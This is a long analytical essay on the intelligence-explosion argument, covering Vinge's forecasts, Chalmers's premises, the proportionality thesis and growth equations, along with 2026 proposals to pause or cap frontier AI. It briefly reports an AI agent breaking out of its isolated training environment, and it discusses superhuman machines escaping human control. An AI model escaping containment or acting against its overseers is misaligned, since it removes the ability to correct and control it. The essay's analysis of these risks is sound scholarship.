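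His threshold also differs from Good's. Good's argument depends on a machine's ability to design other machines. In Vinge's 1993 essay, any entity of greater than human intelligence is enough, including an enhanced person. Vinge also expected still more intelligent entities to follow on a still shorter time scale, and saw "no reason" why progress would not include them. He gave no more argument for this than Good gave for his "unquestionably", but he needed one less, because forecasting becomes harder as soon as the first superior mind appears. He was not consistent about which part mattered most. He calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" in one place and says the same of the intellectual runaway in another.

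Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits. This is a fair criticism of Good's famous paragraph, in which he hoped for a docile machine, but less fair to Good himself, who in 1958 had named extermination as a possible outcome.

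### The forecast and the hardware behind it

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a colleague, Charles Platt, had pointed out that for the previous thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years. The essay's abstract also predicts that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023.

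The forecast rested largely on the steady growth of computing power. Vinge thought it would probably be foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as a brain, but nobody knew how powerful a brain was. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people supposed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the first gap would take about 15 years to close and the second about 50.

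Most of the participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window for the Singularity is almost the same. If the hardware arrives late in that range, little time is left for writing the software, although he expected this to be "a tricky process" with many false starts.

Vinge listed some signs that the Singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Ideas would spread faster. He said that radical ideas took decades to spread when he began writing, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The idea of the Singularity would also become commonplace.

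If the Singularity was not coming, Vinge expected computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate its increasingly complex design. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". This period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a computer has a power of 1,000 and its software an effectiveness of 3, engineers would need hardware with a power of 1,000,000 to double the effectiveness to 6, and a further millionfold increase to double it again. Under this law, exponential growth in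 hardware produces only linear growth in what the software can do.

Vinge described such a failure in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* and again in 2007. Huge software projects would fail, and programs would get bigger with less and less benefit. Customers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would stop improving them even though physics still allowed it.

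### How the signs look in 2026

Vinge feared that hardware progress would end because nobody wanted faster chips, but that has not happened. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s because of heat, and manufacturers kept increasing computing power by making chips that do more things at once. In 2010 Vinge judged that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule. Anthropic now lists chip manufacturing and electricity among the things that might hold AI back, because developers may need more of both than exists. Such a shortage would be a serious obstacle, but it would come from high demand, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge feared.

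Later developments also count against his doubts about software. In 2003 he named two trends to watch, progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological ideas to massively parallel machines. The second describes well how developers came to build today's neural networks. One symptom of failure he listed in 2007 was that software engineers would still be the ones creating software. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025.

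The amount of code written does not settle the matter, since Vinge listed bloated software as a sign of stagnation. Anthropic's engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figures better fit Vinge's 1993 prediction that productive work would fall to a shrinking elite, at least inside one company with unusual access to AI. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review what the models write, and their remaining advantage lies in choosing problems and knowing which results to trust.

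The word "singularity" has become commonplace, but fashion alone could explain that. As for the event itself, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that fully autonomous AI development was "not there yet". The thirty years given in Vinge's abstract have passed, but the window he preferred runs until 2030.

### Later doubts and revisions

Vinge, who died in 2024, never withdrew the forecast. In 2003 he still considered it reasonable, and in 2010 he told friends that he still held to the same dates. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, he allowed more time. He said the Singularity would happen within fifty years if his ideas were right, and that fifty years would otherwise probably be long enough to show in detail why they were wrong.

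Vinge was less certain about the Singularity than his reputation suggests. In the September 2005 talk he called it "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely *non-catastrophic* scenario, which leaves open whether he thought a catastrophe more likely. In the 2007 talk he considered what might happen without a Singularity, including a new nuclear standoff and a long golden age with a smaller and richer population. He found it much more plausible that civilisation would repeatedly collapse and recover, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

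By 2010 he had also revised the four routes. He no longer listed biology separately, and he had added "Digital Gaia", a world in which tiny networked sensors and processors are embedded in people and in everything they make. Because so many approaches were advancing at once, he thought the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, was a better comparison than the rise of humans. The new era might produce many different kinds of mind, unless the first to arrive blocked the others.

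### Would competition make it unavoidable?

Vinge held that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a law against such work would only ensure that someone else reached the Singularity first.

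This is a good argument against stopping alone. Suppose two rivals would both prefer that neither builds the machine, but each would rather race than stop while the other continues. They may well both race if they can't see what the other is doing, but they can stop together if each can check on the other. Vinge's conclusion covers all governments acting at once, so he also needs the premise that they could never check on one another well enough. He did not argue for that premise in the essay.

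Vinge's view of superhuman machines also weakens the argument from competitive advantage. If such a machine would not be anyone's tool, a government that believed him would have little to gain by building one first. But the earlier, controllable machines would still be worth having, and Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it. He imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". Rivals might therefore cross the threshold by accident, even if none of them wanted to. This seems a better argument than competitive advantage alone, but it assumes that nobody can tell when the threshold is near.

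In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way out of the race. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, with some means for developers to verify that others had stopped. It expected to slow down or pause too if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) both describe the proposal as a call for a pause, which is broader than what Anthropic proposed.

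Anthropic's account of the difficulties of a pause supports much of Vinge's case. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly carried on could take the lead. Governments have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the systems and the trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) adds that companies would give up money in a market worth tens of billions while trusting competitors, including those in China, to do the same.

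Nolan doubts that the rivals would agree, and notes that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing the week before. The timing is a reason to question the company's motives, but it doesn't affect whether inspectors could verify a pause. More damagingly, Nolan also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic had tried to be an exception to Vinge's argument, but Kaplan's reasoning is almost exactly the same as Vinge's.

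A temporary pause would not refute Vinge, because his claim has no date. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, go further in principle than a pause by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

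OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its isolated training environment. So a company in a close race can stop, at least for a while. OpenAI also says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Without answers to the last two questions, Vinge's objection to bans also applies to the limits.

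The proposed measure has problems too. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's scores in reply and offered to work on shared measures, which is more cooperation than Vinge's picture of rivals would suggest. But he also warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to make up for. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage, in which it learns by trial and reward to solve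 problems and write code. Developers who reached the limit could therefore put more effort into the later stage.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general ability rose about half as fast as for the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the leading developers' private models behave the same way, a cap that everyone obeyed would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. It might achieve less, because developers under a cap would have a stronger reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

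## Does Good's conclusion follow?

Good went from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion without explaining why the later gains would not shrink. Chalmers filled in the argument in 2010, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as the average human (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human (soon after, absent defeaters).
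3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls the first three steps the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, a much more cautious timescale than Good's or Vinge's. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

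The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, because intelligence is already growing in other ways and would eventually reach the same level. IQ scores, for example, have risen by about three points a decade. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers pointed out that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points. People might then reach the level of AI+, but they would still be nowhere near as far above us as we are above mice.

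A defeater is anything that stops capable designers from using their capacity, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers avoided defining it as anything that prevents a singularity, because the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless there are defeaters would then be true by definition.

### Two arguments for human-level AI

The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain, like the heart and the liver, is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. The next premise is that engineers will one day be able to emulate the brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. A simulation that behaved like a person would count as human-level AI. So there will be human-level AI unless a defeater prevents it.

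This argument doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. A scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read, and engineers could copy a brain's neurons and connections without knowing how they produce thought. Chalmers made much the same point to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who thought designers would first need complete knowledge of their own psychology. Researchers could develop a theory of intelligence afterwards, since they could easily experiment on the emulation.

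The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining internal structure and the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

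The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. In their commentary, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a selection effect that weakens this argument. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. We therefore can't tell from our own existence whether evolution found intelligence easily or got extremely lucky. The octopus is better evidence, because its ancestors separated from ours long before either line was clever, and it still became fairly intelligent. Because of the selection effect, Chalmers rested the equivalence premise mainly on emulation.

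### Could a brain do something no computer can?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem in logic to argue in 1961 that human minds are more than machines. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes the theorem, Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no formal system of mathematics can be complete, because some true statements will never follow from its axioms. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for any consistent system that covers arithmetic. The statement is, in effect, "this statement can't be proved in this system". A consistent system can't prove it, so it is true.

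Lucas considered a computer equivalent to a system of this kind. He argued that a mathematician can see that the computer's Gödel statement is true, but the computer can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes both men as claiming that people can have mathematical insights that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can have.

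The weak point is the assumption that the system is consistent. The mathematician can see only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. A computer can prove that too. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a computer-checked treatment of Gödel's theorems for which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs. To go further than the computer, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. Nobody is likely to know that about a program complicated enough to match a whole human mind, especially since human minds contain plenty of contradictions.

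People also have blind spots of the same sort. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. This limitation did not reduce Lucas's ability to design things.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) offers another objection to the argument. It concludes that the consistency statement Gödel showed to be unprovable from within the system is stronger than real consistency requires, and that the standard axioms of arithmetic can verify the consistency of their own actual derivations. This objection depends on accepting the paper's account of consistency, but the reply about the word "if" is enough to defeat Lucas without it.

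Penrose thought that human understanding relies on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. The AI programs of the time applied rules to symbols, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the brain doesn't work that way. Chalmers replied to both that an AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer. If brains use such quantum processes, engineers could build machines that use them too, and if brains work below the level of symbols, so could an artificial neural network.

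Dreyfus was largely right about the old symbolic programs, but his criticism does little damage to the argument because developers switched to neural networks. Penrose's objection would weaken the argument more, even if the reply to it succeeds. If he were right, ordinary chips could never produce human-level AI, and engineers would have to wait for a physics of the brain that nobody yet has. The equivalence premise might still be true, but the claim that human-level AI will arrive "before long" would be a guess.

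Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator, used the theory of computation to argue against the later steps. An ordinary computer cannot create a machine that computes more than ordinary computers can, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that intelligence varies enormously within a single computational class. If mice, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class, superintelligence may too.

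That leaves people who think the mind is partly non-physical and that its non-physical part affects the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical. He sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way engineers could never copy, though he does not consider the question completely closed.

### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle and Ned Block made a different objection, granting that a machine might behave just like a person. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. Neither case seems to involve real intelligence.

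Chalmers disagrees with them about minds, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He argues that a machine that produces apparently superintelligent results will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. This seems right for the argument at hand. If a machine with no inner life designs a better chip, the next machine can still use that chip to produce better designs.

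The stipulation narrows the conclusion, because an explosion of intelligent behaviour might produce no new minds. That would matter to anyone who hopes to become such a mind. The stipulation also doesn't rebut Lucas or Penrose, who held that people can *do* things that computers can't.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

If Penrose was right, computers should have fallen short of the best human mathematicians where insight matters most, but in 2026 they did not. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list some of the results, including the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős and OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

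The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. Claude is a neural network that runs on ordinary digital chips, so a machine without whatever quantum processes a brain may contain can evidently help with mathematics at this level.

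A defender of Penrose could say, with some justification, that the insight still came from Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, beginning with a simpler case and then moving to one in which he might combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. In the work on Gödel's theorems, a human author similarly fixed the strategy and wrote the statements before Claude proved them. But if the computer can supply crucial ideas and the person's special contribution is to say where to look, the claim that people have a kind of insight no computer can have is much harder to test and less interesting.

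The results do not remove any limits in logic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) explains that AI makes the search for proofs far more effective, but that Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no procedure can settle every mathematical problem. That limit would distinguish people from machines only if people had such a procedure, and nobody has shown that they do.

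De Toffoli and Duede's complaint resembles Searle's, though it concerns our understanding and not the machine's. They think mathematicians should be able to share, follow and learn from a proof, and that the AI proofs fail this test. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

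An unreadable proof is as good as any other by a purely behavioural standard, but mathematicians also value a proof for methods they can use on the next problem. If machine designs were equally hard to understand, the next designer might learn less from them, which would matter for the amplification premise.

Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. A proof checker can confirm a proof without anyone running an experiment, whereas developers have to train and test a new AI design to find out whether it is better. The results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that computers can reason at or above the best human level in one field, but much weaker evidence that they can design better computers.

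### From human level to beyond it

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

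So the argument that best supports the equivalence premise gives little direct support to the next premise. Chalmers thinks emulation would help indirectly, because engineers could modify the emulated brains or run them on faster hardware, and then have them work on other methods. Those other methods, such as direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, all look extendible. For example, engineers who have trained a system to human level can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

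In *Introduction*, his preface to the first set of commentaries, Awret (2012) reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott questioned all three methods and thought hardware breakthroughs were too irregular to rely on. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the step to AI+ requires only a small extension, and that more intelligent machines would find new methods.

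How small the extension is depends on how wide the human range is. One improvement to an average machine would probably make it only slightly better than average, so engineers would need enough improvements to cross the whole range from the average person to the cleverest. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later, in 1997, which just about fits "within decades". The leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning, one of the extendible methods, and developers have kept improving them past the best human level in several fields. The premise therefore looks sound, at least for individual fields.

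### A chain of designers

The amplification premise is the step in the argument that introduces the explosion. Chalmers uses AI₀ for the creators of the first AI+, AI₁ for the first AI+ itself, and δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. If the creators score 100 on some scale and AI₁ scores 110, δ is 10.

AI₁ is 10 points more intelligent than its creators, so Chalmers assumes that it can design something at least 10 points better than anything they could design. They designed AI₁, so their best possible design scores at least 110, and AI₁ can therefore design a machine that scores at least 120. This machine, AI₂, is at least 10 points better than AI₁, so by the same reasoning it can design one that scores at least 130. If every machine builds what it can, the series never stops. Mathematicians call this reasoning induction, because the first machine can design one at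 least 10 points better than itself, and whenever one machine can do this, so can the machine it designs.

McDermott objected that the gains might get exponentially smaller and approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, since a machine counts as the next in the series only if it is at least δ better than its creator. He is right about the definitions, but they don't show that each machine can design one that much better. If AI₁ scores 110 and the best machine it can design scores 115, and that gain is less than δ, there is no AI₂. McDermott's objection is then a reason to doubt that the series continues, and Chalmers accepts that whether it does is a fair question.

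A fixed gain in points per generation may also be too small. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human score, machines that gain 10 points each time need 990 generations to get from 100 to 10,000. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. If each machine is 10 percent better than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and if each is twice as good, it takes seven. He expects these generations to pass quickly because the designers would run on hardware much faster than brains.

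### Where the proportionality thesis could fail

The argument depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

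Good's conclusion would fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible level. This is a good reason to think that higher levels are possible, but it doesn't show how much higher. If the ceiling were twice the human level, evolution would still be well short of it, but nothing could be as far above us as we are above mice.

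Designers might also get stuck at a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because there are so many ways to change an intelligent system, and a design is stuck only if none of them helps. Unlike evolution, designers can also notice a promising design that is quite different from the current one and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

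Even without a ceiling, the thesis could fail if each gain led to a smaller one, as in the earlier example of machines whose gains keep halving. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He replies that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably bring breakthroughs that made the next gain larger than 10 percent.

Chalmers also argues that even if machines couldn't become much more intelligent, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to think about 158 million times as fast as the project did. But the project spent most of its money on plants for producing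 uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster wouldn't make it possible to build those in a second. The argument therefore works well for theoretical problems and much less well for anything that involves construction or experiment.

Finally, design skill may not increase with intelligence. A machine could get better at proving theorems, diagnosing diseases and writing legal opinions without getting any better at designing AI. Its successor would then be no better than what the machine's own creators could have built.

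### The Turing example

Chalmers supports the thesis with one observation, suggesting that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed: "a computer and nothing of importance".

Thorstad has two objections. One is that the example comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then and still deny that it would hold through a long series of machines. Thorstad also has separate reasons, mostly from economics and engineering, to expect the gains to shrink. The objection from a single example is stronger when the process needs more generations. One early success is some evidence about a process that takes seven doublings, but very little evidence about the forty-ninth gain of 10 percent.

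The other objection is that the example confuses intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Thorstad considers restating the example entirely in terms of design skill, but finds that it still fails. It isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, or that the gap in design skill between Turing and the average person was small. His work is a good reason to think the gap was enormous.

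Both objections succeed against the example. They show that Chalmers gave almost no evidence for the proportionality thesis, not that the thesis is false. He half conceded this in 2012, when he wrote that he had no knockdown argument, that the success of his case might depend largely on the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Aleksander may have come closer to doing so than Chalmers suggests, since Awret describes him as arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

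The 2012 reply also contains a parody that a teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested to Chalmers. The parody defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and the parody concludes that there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects such an explosion. We may not know how to produce a superteacher, a teacher who is 10 percent better may not turn out pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limited capacity.

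The parody has the same form as Good's paragraph, so the form alone can't make an intelligence explosion plausible. AI design has one clear advantage over teaching, because a designer can give the next machine more memory and processors. Whether skill carries over from each generation to the next is as open a question for machines as for teachers.

### Changing the scale

Another problem is that whether gains count as "proportionate" depends on how people measure intelligence. Suppose five machines in a row score 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each score is double the last, as the thesis requires. If somebody instead reports the base-2 logarithm of each score, the same machines score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the gains are 100 percent, 50 percent, 33 percent and 25 percent. The thesis is true on the first scale and false on the second.

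Both scales rank the machines in the same order, so a contest between the machines could not show which scale is correct. Chess uses a logarithmic scale, the Elo rating system, under which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent over a long match. If each new version of a program gains 400 rating points, the program is improving steadily as measured by its rating, but about tenfold per version as measured by its expected results against the previous version.

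Chalmers recognised the problem and restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence closely enough for "far above human level" to keep its ordinary meaning. This is reasonable, but intuition is only a rough guide. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than the average physicist, but few could say whether he was 10 percent or ten times more intelligent.

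### Programming skill in place of intelligence

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that there is any single quantity called intelligence, so Chalmers restated the argument without it, using two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that we can create systems with more G than we have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about, and it must be related to G so that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

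His example of G is programming skill. Suppose human programmers score 100 and can write a program that scores 110. The program is 1.1 times as good as they are, so it can write a program at least 1.1 times as good as the best they can write, with a score of at least 121. The next scores at least 133, and after 49 generations the score has risen more than a hundredfold. H might be some specific reasoning ability. If a hundredfold increase in that ability required a thousandfold increase in programming skill, it would take 73 generations.

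An advantage of this version is that machines don't have to match people at everything before the process starts. A program that was bad at conversation could start it if it programmed well enough. This version also makes clear that one ability, such as programming, might explode while another, such as making peace, stayed where it was. Chalmers replies that H could also rise indirectly, since a programmer who can't make peace might still write a program that can. He thinks that is more plausible for some capacities than for others.

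Chalmers's formal version still includes the proportionality thesis, as part of the definition of a self-amplifying capacity, and it still has the problem of scale. It requires only that a measure of G put systems in the right order, though Chalmers adds that one might also want the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity. Without that stricter requirement, almost any series of improvements can be made to look like an explosion. For example, suppose successive machines lead people by 10 points, then 15, then 17.5, but never reach 20. If each system's score is 1 divided by its distance from 20, people score 1/20 and the first three machines score 1/10, 1/5 and 1/2.5. The score doubles with every generation and has no upper limit, even though the gains in points shrink towards zero.

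Measuring H exposes the trick. If H is the number of diseases a machine can cure, or the time it takes to design a working chip, it will stop improving when the machines do, even if the score for G keeps rising. So anyone who claims that a capacity is exploding should be able to point to something useful that is improving with it, measured on a scale chosen beforehand.

### Defeaters, and what is left to evidence

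Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be motivation. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they judged that successors would be against their interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create greater machines could still do so if it came first, but other AI+ systems might stop it if it came later. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about prevention, they made the same argument about competition as Vinge. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

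Shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers lists limited resources among the defeaters, but he admits that one could also say that designers without the resources never had the capacity. If running out of chips or electricity counts as a defeater, the conclusion is easy to defend, but it no longer gives a reason to expect an explosion in a world where those run short.

Good's conclusion follows from Chalmers's premises. The equivalence premise is plausible, since none of the philosophical objections gives a strong reason to think that machines can't match human behaviour. The extension premise is also plausible, now that machine learning systems outperform the best people in several fields. But neither premise produces an explosion. The premise that does depends on a claim about the size of successive gains, which philosophers can state precisely but can't establish by argument. A machine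 that outperforms its human designers provides only one gain, and researchers would also need the machine it designs to compare that gain with the next.

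## When does self-improvement run away, and when does it level off?

When each machine designs a better one, improvement may run away, continue steadily or almost stop. The outcome depends on how the gains change from one machine to the next and how long each machine takes to produce its successor.

Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 percent gain that leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the original designers score 100, the first three generations of machines score 110, 115.5 and about 118.4, and later generations level off at about 121. With constant gains of 10 percent, a thousandfold rise takes 73 generations.

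Gains can also keep shrinking without the total ever levelling off. Suppose the first generation of machines raises the score by 10 percent, and later generations raise it by a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on. The score then has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double. "Diminishing returns" can therefore mean a hard limit or no limit, and it would be hard to tell which from the first few generations.

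In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a harsher case that he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI's gain from improving itself is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. In base 2, 1,024 units of work produce a gain of 10. If the AI adds those 10 units to its effort, 1,034 units produce a gain of 10.014, and a further round makes almost no difference. Yudkowsky presents this as the sceptics' case and argues for much higher returns himself.

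### How long each generation takes

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that fission products released later, as they broke down. Yudkowsky points out that with the same factor and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

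The speed explosion depends entirely on each generation taking less time than the last. In the version described earlier, computing speed doubles after two years, then one, then half a year and so on, for a total of four years. Yudkowsky (1996) used this sum on the Extropians mailing list to answer Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that faster computers alone would outpace the difficulty of any task, however it grew.

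This reply depends on the assumption that each doubling of speed will always take two years' worth of thinking, which Hanson doubted. Suppose each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last. The designers also think twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes two calendar years, and speed grows exponentially without becoming infinite. If each doubling takes three times as much thinking as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 calendar years, and progress slows down. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant the sum to illustrate feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation, partly because nothing justified extrapolating the doubling time indefinitely.

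### Three kinds of growth

A single equation covers most of these possibilities. Let I be the level of intelligence, or of any other ability that machines use to improve machines. The expression dI/dt means the rate at which I is rising at a given moment, for instance in points per year. The equation is:

dI/dt = cI^p

The constant c sets the speed at the start, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent makes progress twice as fast, in points per year. If p is 2, it makes progress four times as fast, and if p is 0.5, only 1.41 times as fast. The table shows what happens to a score that starts at 1 and initially rises at 10 percent a year.

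| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

With p below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. With p above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and the score goes to infinity at a definite date. For a score that starts at 1, the time until that date is:

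T = 1/((p − 1)c)

(For any other starting score, divide the result by that score raised to the power p − 1.) With c at 0.1, the formula gives ten years when p is 2, a hundred years when p is 1.1, and a thousand years when p is 1.01.

After one year the three columns are nearly identical. Even after ten years, a process with p at 1.1 has multiplied the score by 2.87 and an exponential one by 2.72. Few measurements of intelligence are precise enough to tell those apart, so early progress is poor evidence about whether a process will run away.

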